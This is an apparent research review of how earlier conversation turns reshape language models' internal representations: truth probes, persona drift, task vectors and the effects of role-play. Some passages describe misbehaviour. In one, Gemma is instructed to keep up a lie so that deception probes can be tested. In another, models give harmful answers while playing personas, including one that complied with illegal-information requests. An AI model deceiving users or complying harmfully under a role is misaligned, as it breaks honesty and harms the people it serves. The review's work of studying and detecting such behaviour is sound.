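Lampinen and colleagues chose the probe's layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions after the conversations they were testing, which favours layers where the margin on those questions persists. However, generic questions kept a higher margin than topic questions in every layer they could analyse, from about layer 24 onwards, so the contrast doesn't depend on which of these layers they chose.

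Probes trained with and without the opposite-day examples gave similar results on both conversations. So either the reversal has a different cause from the one the extra training was meant to remove, or the training removed that cause only for the opposite-day game.

### Who makes the claims

The effect of replaying a conversation might depend on text that the model would not have written. Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma write its own replies to the user's messages from the consciousness conversation, changing those messages only where the replies required it. The topic margin reversed much as it had in the replay. This supports using replayed conversations to study carry-over, although it is a single comparison on one topic.

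Another test used a dialogue, written by a large language model, in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores rose and fell depending on which side was speaking. Both sides' arguments stayed in the context, so the presence of a claim there can't explain the changes.

Stories had less effect. When the user asked for science fiction and the assistant wrote about a civilization inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma shifted it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit pretence. But the stories also made different claims from the conversations; none was about chakras, for example. Presenting the same claims once as fiction and once as the assistant's own statements would show how much the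 pretence matters.

The closing self-critique moved the margin for chakra questions back towards the factual answers but did not make it positive. It also unexpectedly lowered the margin for generic questions. The model still answered 94.8% of the general facts correctly, almost the same as before the critique, so a smaller margin does not by itself indicate worse answers.

### Other models, an unsupervised probe and steering

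The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to size itself or to the small model making less use of long contexts. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but the researchers could not test it on the longer conversations because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right, close to chance, even without any earlier turns.

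The reversal also occurs with Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It looks for a direction that labels the two answers to a question consistently, without any information about which is correct. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of the generic questions correctly when there were no earlier turns. After the conversations, these probes often did worse than chance on the topic questions and often on the generic ones. The supervised logistic regression probe was more robust.

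The steering experiments used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". Adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" when there were no earlier turns, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. In the consciousness conversation, it still pushed the model towards "Yes".

One possible explanation is that the direction represents "Yes" as the correct answer, and the chakra conversation has led the model to give the opposite of what is correct. Strengthening the signal for "Yes" would then produce more "No" answers. If so, the model still has information about the truth before it answers, and the conversation has changed how later layers use it. This is speculative, since the effect of steering reversed in only one of the two conversations. The experiment also doesn't show whether the factuality direction itself affects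 answers, because that direction comes from a token after the model's answer.

### Belief, role or a mislabelled direction

The reversed margins have at least three possible explanations. The conversation may have changed what the model believes. It may have given the model a role to play, so that the scores reflect the views of that role. Or the direction may not have measured truth even before the conversation began.

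The evidence does not fit well with a lasting change of belief. In the argument, the scores reversed whenever the speaker changed, and in the chakra conversation a single exchange undid part of the shift. The chakra conversation did change the model's belief if "belief" means only whatever determines its answers at the moment, but beliefs in that sense could change with every message.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the role-based explanation. The argument supports it, and so does the weaker effect of stories, where the assistant is an author and not a believer. But a role alone may not be enough to reverse a probe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and tested it on claims those figures would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. When given a prompt describing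 the character, the model identified itself as that character every time. The truth probe scored the character's false beliefs slightly closer to true than other falsehoods on the same topics, but not within the range of true statements.

Repeated assertions on a topic may have a larger effect than a role description, which could explain why a role had so little effect in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. Their model received a description of a character or facts from its life, whereas Gemma's context contained several turns in which it had apparently already made the claims in question. Sturgeon and colleagues also read the hidden state at the end of a statement in a user message, not at an answer by the assistant. This difference may matter less, because they report that placing the statements in the assistant's message did not change the results much. The two studies also used different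 models and training data for their probes, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) supports the possibility that the direction never measured truth. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions, labelled as correct or incorrect, and then applied it unchanged to the next turn. When the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649. The probe's score rose when the model kept a wrong answer after the user merely asked again, and when the model switched to a correct answer the user supplied. The score fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer.

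Tran concludes that the score follows the answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true. On questions outside the probe's training set, the rise on repeated wrong answers held up for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. Tran did no steering, so the result does not show whether the model uses this information.

In Jayabahu's game, the probes trained on allies still ranked the true bit correctly in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones, where the model prepares its answer. The reversal in Gemma instead appeared in the first layers where factuality could be reliably decoded and continued through the rest, so it doesn't look like a simple effect of late layers preparing the next word.

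*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a truth direction might depend on context from the start. It shows that such a direction can arise in a small model because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A direction learned this way could reflect the kind of text the model is processing as well as whether a single sentence is true. In the chakra conversation, however, the change was specific to the topic. If the conversation had only marked the whole text as unreliable, the scores for general facts should have reversed too.

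The explanation that fits most of these results is that the model is playing a role and the direction labelled "truth" represents something else. The probe may measure something like "what the current speaker would hold to be true on this topic", which matches the truth in ordinary conversations and on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments don't establish this, because they covered only a few conversations and concepts, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing.

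To test this explanation, researchers could train a new probe on a more varied dataset, including several conversations in which the assistant sincerely defends different falsehoods, with every answer labelled by its actual truth. If the new probe classified chakra questions correctly after the chakra conversation, the hidden states would still contain information about which answers are true, and the original direction would have measured something else. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

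### How far context turns a direction

A truth direction can become less useful without reversing. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that truth probes respond to related sentences earlier in the text. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured in *How Context Shapes Truth* how much the underlying vectors change direction when a prompt includes a relevant document.

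For each statement, they had a model either support or refute it, and subtracted the hidden state before the false completion from the state before the true one. They call the result a truth vector, and compare the vector without the document, $v_{\text{nc}}$, with the vector when the document is present, $v_{\text{c}}$:

$$\theta=\arccos\frac{v_{\text{c}}\cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\|v_{\text{c}}\|\,\|v_{\text{nc}}\|}.$$

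In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle between them stayed stable or grew again, depending on the model and dataset. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vectors further than documents that agreed with it.

If the truth vector rotates by an angle $\theta$ but keeps its length, the separation between true and false statements along the old direction is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. Half of the separation remains at 60 degrees and none at 90. Beyond 90 degrees, true statements score lower than false ones, which corresponds to the negative margins in Gemma, at least for the topic questions. Adarsh and colleagues also found that context usually lengthened the truth vectors, which can make up for part of the loss at moderate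 angles but can't prevent a reversal.

These angles compare single statements, and any change to a prompt turns such a vector somewhat, so an angle above zero is weak evidence that the general meaning of a direction has changed. The difference in angle between contradicting and agreeing documents is more informative.

### Methods that ignore order

Lampinen and colleagues extend their warning to sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to find features in hidden states without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state $x_t$ as $Dz_t$, a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary $D$. Users commonly give each vector a description, such as "optimism" or "slang", and apply that description wherever the vector is active.

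Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examine what this method assumes about sequences. Its training objective is essentially

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\|x_t-Dz_t\|^2+\lambda R(z_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ penalizes the use of many features at once. Each token contributes its own separate penalty. In Bayesian terms, adding separate penalties amounts to assuming that the features at one position are independent of those at every other position:

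$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)=\prod_t P(z_t).$$

The objective also assumes that tokens need about the same number of features early and late in a text.

Hidden states violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the states became more complex as a text went on, and that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a state. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier states to predict part of the current one, then applies a sparse autoencoder to the remainder. It reconstructed hidden states about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders.

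They tested the method on the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats. In a two-dimensional map of the results, the predictable part separated user from assistant tokens and followed a smooth path through each conversation. Ordinary sparse autoencoders gave jagged paths, with a crookedness score of about 25 to 30, compared with 2 for the predictable part. Most of these excerpts contained only one turn, and none was long enough to study carry-over between many replies.

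The paper shows that sparse autoencoders leave out relations between positions, but it doesn't show that their features change meaning. A feature for "the assistant is speaking" could mean the same thing at every token and still violate the assumption of independence between positions, because it could be active for 50 tokens in a row. The reversals in Gemma are more direct evidence of changing meaning, but they come from supervised probes and Contrast-Consistent Search, not from sparse autoencoder features. Tracking labelled features through the chakra conversation would connect the two findings. Lubana and colleagues say that their method still assumes independence for the part it can't predict, and that they haven't yet tested its features thoroughly by intervening on them.

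### Probes that hold up over long contexts

Some probes remain accurate as contexts grow, but these successes mostly concern a problem other than reversal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect attempts to misuse Google's Gemini model for cyberattacks. On very long prompts, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of attacks, while a probe that took the highest average within any ten-token window missed 3%.

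The averaging probe failed because a short harmful passage barely affects an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The window fixes this, but it would not help with a direction that has reversed, because the highest score would then come from the wrong passage.

*Legible Failures* (2026) studied models that mix up which facts belong to which entity in a prompt, and its probes also worked when the surrounding text changed. A probe that stayed fixed after training detected errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, even with unfamiliar filler text or vocabulary. With two such changes at once, it did better in five of the six. The filler made the task harder but contained nothing that would lead the model to defend a false claim, so this robustness may not carry over to a conversation like the one about chakras.

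*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, describes a test closer to that situation, with a long gap between a claim and the point where the model may have to defend it. Gemma 3 27B first answers a factual question. The user expresses doubt, asks for an analysis of a long passage, and then asks whether the original answer was a lie. The instructions tell the model either to be honest or to maintain the lie. Contexts in this part of the test set range from about 5,500 to 190,000 tokens.

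### Measuring carry-over with a probe

Suppose a researcher trains a factuality probe on isolated questions, then uses it to test whether an early mistake makes a model treat related falsehoods as true. If the correct answers score lower at turn ten, the mistake may have had this effect, or the probe's direction may now track something other than factuality. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations, even if the probe was perfectly accurate at turn one.

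Control questions help detect a reversal only if they concern the same topic as the conversation. In both long conversations, the probe's margins reversed on questions about the topic but held on generic questions. A researcher who checked the probe only on generic questions, such as one about the boiling point of water, would have wrongly trusted it on questions about chakras.

Training a new probe at each turn can itself change the scores. Jayabahu demonstrated this with 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Newly trained probes gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on honest answers, but on the same deceptive answers the newly trained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. But when the model had to infer the secret bit instead of reading it in the prompt, one fixed probe fell to 0.282 while newly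 trained ones reached 1.000. He recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

It also helps to measure the model's judgement without relying on a direction. After the user had argued for wrong answers, Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B whether its current answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". This probability separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as before (an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.852 earlier), while the probe had become much less accurate. The result comes from one model and one set of trivia questions. A model playing a believer might confirm its false claims when asked, so this check also needs testing after a conversation like the one about chakras.

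## Earlier turns as evidence about task, source and role

A truth direction that follows the current speaker's views would make sense if models infer from the conversation who is speaking. Inferring the source would help a model predict its training texts, which usually aren't labeled with their source. On this account, an earlier error is evidence of a careless source, which will probably make more errors.

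### Careful and careless sources

Suppose that all text comes either from careful sources, which get 5% of their answers wrong, or from careless ones, which get 60% wrong. A reader who starts out 90% sure that the source is careful should expect the first answer to be wrong with probability $0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.6=10.5\%$.

The first answer turns out to be wrong. Bayes' rule weights each kind of source by how likely it was to produce that answer:

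$$P(\text{careless}\mid\text{error})=\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.105}\approx0.571 .$$

The expected error rate for the next answer is now $0.429\times0.05+0.571\times0.6\approx36.4\%$. It rises to 56.8% after a second error, and further errors can't raise it above 60%.

A correct answer is weaker evidence about whether a source is careful than an error is. A careless source is 12 times as likely as a careful one to make an error, but a careful source is only about 2.4 times as likely as a careless one to answer correctly. It therefore takes about three correct answers to offset one error.

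In this example, each source makes its errors independently. Errors cluster in the text only because some sources make more of them than others, which Heckman calls spurious dependence. But when a model that has learned to predict such text writes its own, its first error becomes evidence in the context of a careless source, which raises the probability of more errors. Differences between human authors thus produce true state dependence in the model.

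If a model samples every answer from these probabilities, its average error rate over many conversations stays at 10.5% on every turn. The error rate rises after an initial error and falls slightly after an initial correct answer (to 7.5% on the next turn), and these changes cancel out on average. For a well-calibrated model, inference about the source could therefore explain why planted errors lowered accuracy in the running sum, but not why average accuracy falls as ordinary runs get longer. With greedy decoding or poor calibration, the changes may not cancel out.

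### How a network could learn to track truth

The account requires false statements to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Among events with a definite status, 2.1% had not happened. If one event in an article had not happened, the chance that another in the same article had not happened was about 4.3%, twice the overall rate. This is weak support, because the labels don't measure how often journalists make false claims. An accurate report can mention several events that didn't happen, such as a cancelled meeting and the speeches planned for it.

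Their small model shows more clearly how a network could use such clustering. Each training text contains two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris" and "Churchill, British". In most texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. Whether the first attribute is correct therefore helps predict the second.

In the simplest version, which has one attention layer, the network adds a vector for the attribute it has memorized for the first subject and subtracts one for the attribute that actually appears. If the attributes match, the vectors largely cancel. If they don't, both vectors remain and make the hidden state longer. The network then normalizes the state by dividing it by its length.

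Suppose the part of the state that favours the correct second attribute has length 3, and a mismatch adds a part of length 4 at a right angle to it. After a true pair, normalization scales the useful part to 1. After a false pair, the whole state has length 5, so normalization scales the useful part to only 0.6 and the prediction becomes less confident. The same step lets a linear probe separate true from false pairs.

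Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version that had to learn its attention and token vectors, with false attributes in 1% of the texts. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. When all the training texts were true, this version never developed one.

They then tested a prediction of the theory in Llama 3 8B, using statements about which languages people speak. After two false statements, the probability of the correct answer to the next one was 4.55 times lower than after two true statements. Adding a truth direction to the hidden states in layer 11 tended to raise that probability again.

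However, the statements all had the same form, so the false ones also fit a narrower rule, "name the wrong language". A model could follow that rule without inferring anything about how reliable the source is in general. False statements on unrelated subjects would have been a better test. Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably one of several that can produce a truth direction.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

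Tasks are easier to isolate than reliability, and they provided the first good evidence that a model can condense its context. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single hidden state could carry what the examples demonstrate:

1. They gave the model the examples followed by an unrelated query, "Plum →".
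2. They recorded the hidden state at the last arrow, after a layer near the middle of the network.
3. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the state at the arrow, in the same layer, with the recorded one.

The second run contains no examples, and the recorded state contains nothing about corn, so the model needs both to answer correctly. Across 18 tasks and models of up to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with examples. With neither the examples nor the recorded state, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

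The recorded state could override examples in the prompt. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense but the state came from a task that changed them to "-ing" forms, the model gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that carry information about the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples, which made the task unclear, then restored one head's normal output at a time and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten most influential heads to get a "function vector" for each task. When the prompt contained no examples, adding this vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, a vector from 100 heads raised it from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly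 when given ten examples.

The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'x' means" with an antonym 55% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the vector. Yin and Steinhardt later compared this type of head with induction heads.

More recent studies suggest limits to the idea that one vector contains the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector works like a single example blended from all the examples in the original prompt. If so, it should fail on tasks that no single example can specify. They built one-to-one mappings for which their theory rules out success, and task vectors failed on them in real models. Inserting several vectors into a prompt with a few examples improved results on a range of tasks.

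*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that a probe could identify the task from the hidden states with 100% accuracy, yet replacing the state at one position never transferred the task. Replacing the states at several positions together, about 30% of the way through the layers, transferred it 96% of the time. The paper concludes that models spread a task's identity over the tokens of the example answers.

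This seems to contradict Hendel and colleagues, who succeeded by changing the state at one position. The form of the answers may partly explain the difference. Hendel and colleagues used only one-token answers, whereas the later study attributes its results to templates that extend over the output. Chat replies are much longer than one token, so the distributed case is probably more relevant to carry-over. If a series of earlier replies establishes a way of answering, changing the state at a single token may leave most of it in place.

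The task can also be a consistent mistake, like the "add one" rule that Ye and colleagues traced to six heads in Gemma-2 9B.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Context can also change how a model represents individual words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid, then generated a long list by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours. Llama-3.1-8B received only the list and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

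For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states from its recent occurrences. As the list grew, these averages rearranged themselves until a two-dimensional map of them resembled the grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours:

$$E=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}\|h_i-h_j\|^2 .$$

If three words in a row had states 0, 4 and 1, each a single number, the energy would be $16+9=25$. If the states moved to 0, 1 and 2, it would be 2. In Llama, the energy was lowest shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The rise also didn't match the accuracy a model would achieve by repeating neighbours it had already seen.

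Another experiment used the days of the week in a scrambled circular order. The two main directions of variation in the hidden states still showed the usual order of the week, and the next two showed the new one. With enough context, however, the model used the new order rather than the usual one to choose the next word.

Part of this geometry might arise without any inference about a grid. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours on the grid. An attention head that adds some of the previous token's vector to the current state would therefore make the average states of neighbouring words more similar. The test against repetition doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the model's answers. In a preliminary experiment, changing the states along the main directions affected the model's ability to choose valid neighbours, so the geometry is probably not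 just a by-product.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task and found that such arrangements form, but that models often can't apply them flexibly.

### One equation for context and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose that earlier turns and activation steering both change the model's degree of belief in a concept. Earlier turns supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior probability.

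In each turn of their experiments, the user asks whether a statement is something the model would say. A planted assistant reply answers "Yes" or "No" as a certain character would, for example a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. After up to 128 such turns, the model answers a question about a new statement. "Yes" fits the character for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so repeating the more common answer would not help.

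Let $p$ be the probability of the answer that fits the character, $N$ the number of earlier turns and $m$ the strength of steering. The proposed formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ gives the log-odds before any turns or steering, and $a$ determines how much steering changes them. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how evidence accumulates. In the example of the two sources, every error adds $\ln 12\approx2.5$ to the log-odds that the source is careless, which corresponds to $\alpha=0$. When $\alpha$ is larger, later turns add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this because previous studies had found that pattern in language models.

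Take $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, which are invented values. Without steering, the probability of an answer in character is 12% after 4 turns, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. In general, it reaches 50% at

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds would move the crossing point from 16 turns to 9. A small amount of steering can therefore have a large effect on a conversation close to the crossing point and almost none on one far from it.

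Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to average probabilities at 29 steering strengths and 25 turn counts. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over five characters. The correlation for the crossing points was 0.97. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar overall fit but needed only a few turns to take on the characters.

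These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each test left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, so most predictions were interpolations between known values. No test left out the longer conversations. Probabilities that rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1 would also correlate highly with many S-shaped formulas. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model tends to claim anyway, such as an interest in science.

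The formula fails when steering is very strong. It predicts probabilities close to 0 or 1, but the models' answers moved towards 50%, even after many turns. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The fit describes averages over 100 random sets of earlier turns, so it may not predict a single conversation well. The theory covers only a choice between a concept and its opposite.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea of a single belief. Bigelow and colleagues derived steering vectors from single questions and from prompts with several earlier turns. After scaling the vectors to equal magnitude, they found that those from the longer prompts had a weaker effect. They had expected otherwise and have no explanation yet.

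### The assistant as one role among many

The characters in these experiments are an extreme case of the role-playing in all chats, since "helpful assistant" is also a role that a model learns in training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B with thinking off, and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that measures how close a model is to this role.

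Lu and colleagues asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. A second model judged whether the first was playing the role. For each role, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the accepted replies. They then subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average of the model's normal replies. The result is the assistant axis, and a reply's position on it is the reply's average hidden state projected onto the axis.

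Steering models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to claim a human name or life history, and strong steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character.

Lu and colleagues measured how the position changes during a chat by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. They moved away from it when the user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its nature and awareness. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift.

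The data mostly suggest that each user message sets the model's position largely afresh, rather than moving it a little further from where it was, as the word "drift" implies. An embedding of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. If each message pushed the model by some distance, it should predict that change well. The low figure makes sense if messages largely set the position, because two similar messages in a row would then lead to similar positions, and the small change between them would be mostly noise.

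Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the earlier position, but they did not use the earlier position as a predictor, so they have not compared the two directly. The latest message also partly reflects the earlier conversation, because the simulated user was responding to the model's previous replies. A direct test would put the same final message after conversations that had reached different positions.

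One of the example conversations suggests that earlier turns matter for a while. The first message told Qwen to act as a broker of illegal financial information, and Qwen's position returned to the normal range only after several requests for ordinary explanations. It then refused a new harmful request in half of the samples, whereas it had consistently complied with such requests before.

In a larger experiment, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 first turns in which the model played a role and answered a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. First replies further from the assistant end tended to be followed by more harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the instruction to play the role was still in the context, so it could have caused both the distance and the harmful replies. Distance was also not enough to predict harm, since angels and demons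 were about equally far from the assistant end but demons gave more harmful answers.

To stabilize the models, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum, they change each hidden state to

$$h' = h-v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0).$$

If the minimum is 5, a state at 2 moves up to 5 and a state at 7 stays unchanged. Applied to several layers at once, this "activation capping" reduced harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The layers and the minimum were chosen because they did well on these same evaluations, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

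Nobody has yet measured whether the conversations in which Lampinen and colleagues saw factuality margins reverse also moved Gemma along an assistant axis.

### Changes of opinion

If context gives a model a role, it should also change the opinions the model expresses. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In some tasks, two models debated a question or one tried to persuade the other, for ten rounds. In others, a model read long political texts or researched a political topic. These are the percentages of stated opinions that changed:

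| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The first two columns are not directly comparable with the last two. The debates were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, some of which were chosen because the models disagreed about them, while the reading and research tasks used political questions. Some answers may also have changed only because models don't always answer the same question the same way.

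Geng and colleagues also measured actions, with tasks in which a model's choice of tool implied an opinion. After debates, GPT-5 changed its choice in 40.6% of cases. During persuasion, stated opinions changed mainly in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

A model might change its opinion because it has read good arguments, without inferring anything about a role. Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of arguments from that of an inferred role by masking the sentences most relevant to each question. In a smaller set of texts and questions, 90% of Grok 4's opinions changed after it read conservative texts, both with the full texts and with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. They take this as a sign that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information.

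The evidence for this is mixed. The texts could be up to 80,000 words long, so 200 sentences may be a small part of one, and the rest could still contain relevant arguments. Grok's opinions also changed just as often when it received only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts. Either part of the material was enough, which is consistent with Grok making inferences from a general political slant, but also with the texts containing many similar arguments. Geng and colleagues did not examine hidden states, and they leave the mechanism open.

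### Describing outputs and identifying a mechanism

Bayes' rule may describe a model's behavior without describing the computation that produces it. This objection applies especially to the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, because softmax turns a steady rise in any score into an S-shaped rise in probability. Any two influences that add to the same score also add in log-odds.

A model could, for example, produce the same results without representing a character, merely by copying the answers given to similar statements earlier. More turns would supply more matches, steering could shift the curve, and the crossing point would be predictable. The constant $\alpha$ adds to the problem, since Bigelow and colleagues introduced it to match the slower learning of real models and did not derive it from Bayes' rule.

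They acknowledge that they don't know which algorithm the models use or where the network carries it out. They refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves from the algorithm it uses and the physical mechanism. An account of the problem can be correct and useful while the algorithm and mechanism remain unknown.

That defence is fair only if the account makes predictions that simpler ones don't. The most useful predictions concern errors with an innocent explanation. If the user deliberately asks for a wrong answer, careful and careless sources will both give one, so the answer is no evidence about the source, and the expected error rate for the next ordinary question stays at 10.5%. A mechanism that only copies earlier answers would respond to the wrong answer whether or not the user had asked for it. The weaker effect of stories in the experiments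 by Lampinen and colleagues fits this prediction, although the stories and the conversations contained different claims.

The account also predicts that a mistake experts often make should have little effect on later answers, while one that only a careless writer would make should have a large effect, including on unrelated subjects. An experimenter could test this by planting the same number of mistakes in two otherwise identical conversations, using the first kind in one and the second kind in the other.

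Different kinds of evidence for the same source or role should lead to a similar state inside the network, and holding that state fixed should remove their effect on the next reply. The steering by Ravfogel and colleagues and the capping by Lu and colleagues come closest to such a test. But both changed the hidden states along particular directions at every position, including those from which the model produces its new answer. They show that these directions influence answers, but not that earlier turns affect answers through them.

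## Replacing earlier replies and altering their stored activations

Researchers directly test whether earlier turns affect a reply by changing those turns and letting the conversation continue. Some rewrite the text of earlier replies, while others keep the text and alter the activations the network stored while processing it.

### A task in pieces

Much of the work on rewriting replies uses a kind of conversation that Laban and Hayashi (2025) introduced in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 tasks that a user could state in one message and split each into short pieces. One is a school math problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per turn. The first four pieces include the rate of 20 an hour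 and the goal of 60, but not the melting. If the model answers "three hours" at that point, that answer is already in the context when the user mentions the melting, which makes the correct answer five hours.

Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when the task arrived in pieces over several messages. Rewording the task explains little of this drop, because the same pieces in a single message gave 95% of the original score. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and found that the 90th percentile of the scores fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success depended much more on how each conversation went.

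Premature answers are one possible cause. In coding and mathematics conversations, models averaged 30.9 points when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, compared with 64.4 when they first tried in the last fifth. But the experiment didn't control when models answered, so the problems they answered early may differ from those they answered late.

A variant with a final summary gives better evidence that something in the earlier conversation lowers performance. In this variant, the user's last message restated every piece of the task. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. These drops of 14 and 18 points could come from the model's earlier replies, the user's incomplete requests, or the longer context.

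Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the performance loss to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. Training results support the view that the models don't lack the ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a task given in pieces as they would to the complete task. The models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. Neither paper establishes how much of the original loss came from the models' own replies.

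### Leaving out the replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested mathematics problems split across several user messages. They kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier model reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]", and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that this fixed, the original failure began when the model invented a detail in an early reply and then treated it as given. The placeholder version also told the model to focus on the latest message, which may have helped by itself.

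They also tested four models on 350 real conversations, with GPT-5 as the judge. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked at least as well as the full replies, and the most recent turn alone was often enough. Quality fell slightly when the models saw only the user's messages, and fell a lot when they saw no history. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense on their own, which partly explains why the models could do without so much of the history. The replies in these histories came from the original chats, so the main comparison measures the effect of having an assistant's replies in the context, which were not necessarily the model's own.

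Huang and colleagues then looked for errors and habits that spread from one reply to the next. Using a language model, they found them in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In a typical case, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The new code kept a setting that suited only UMAP.

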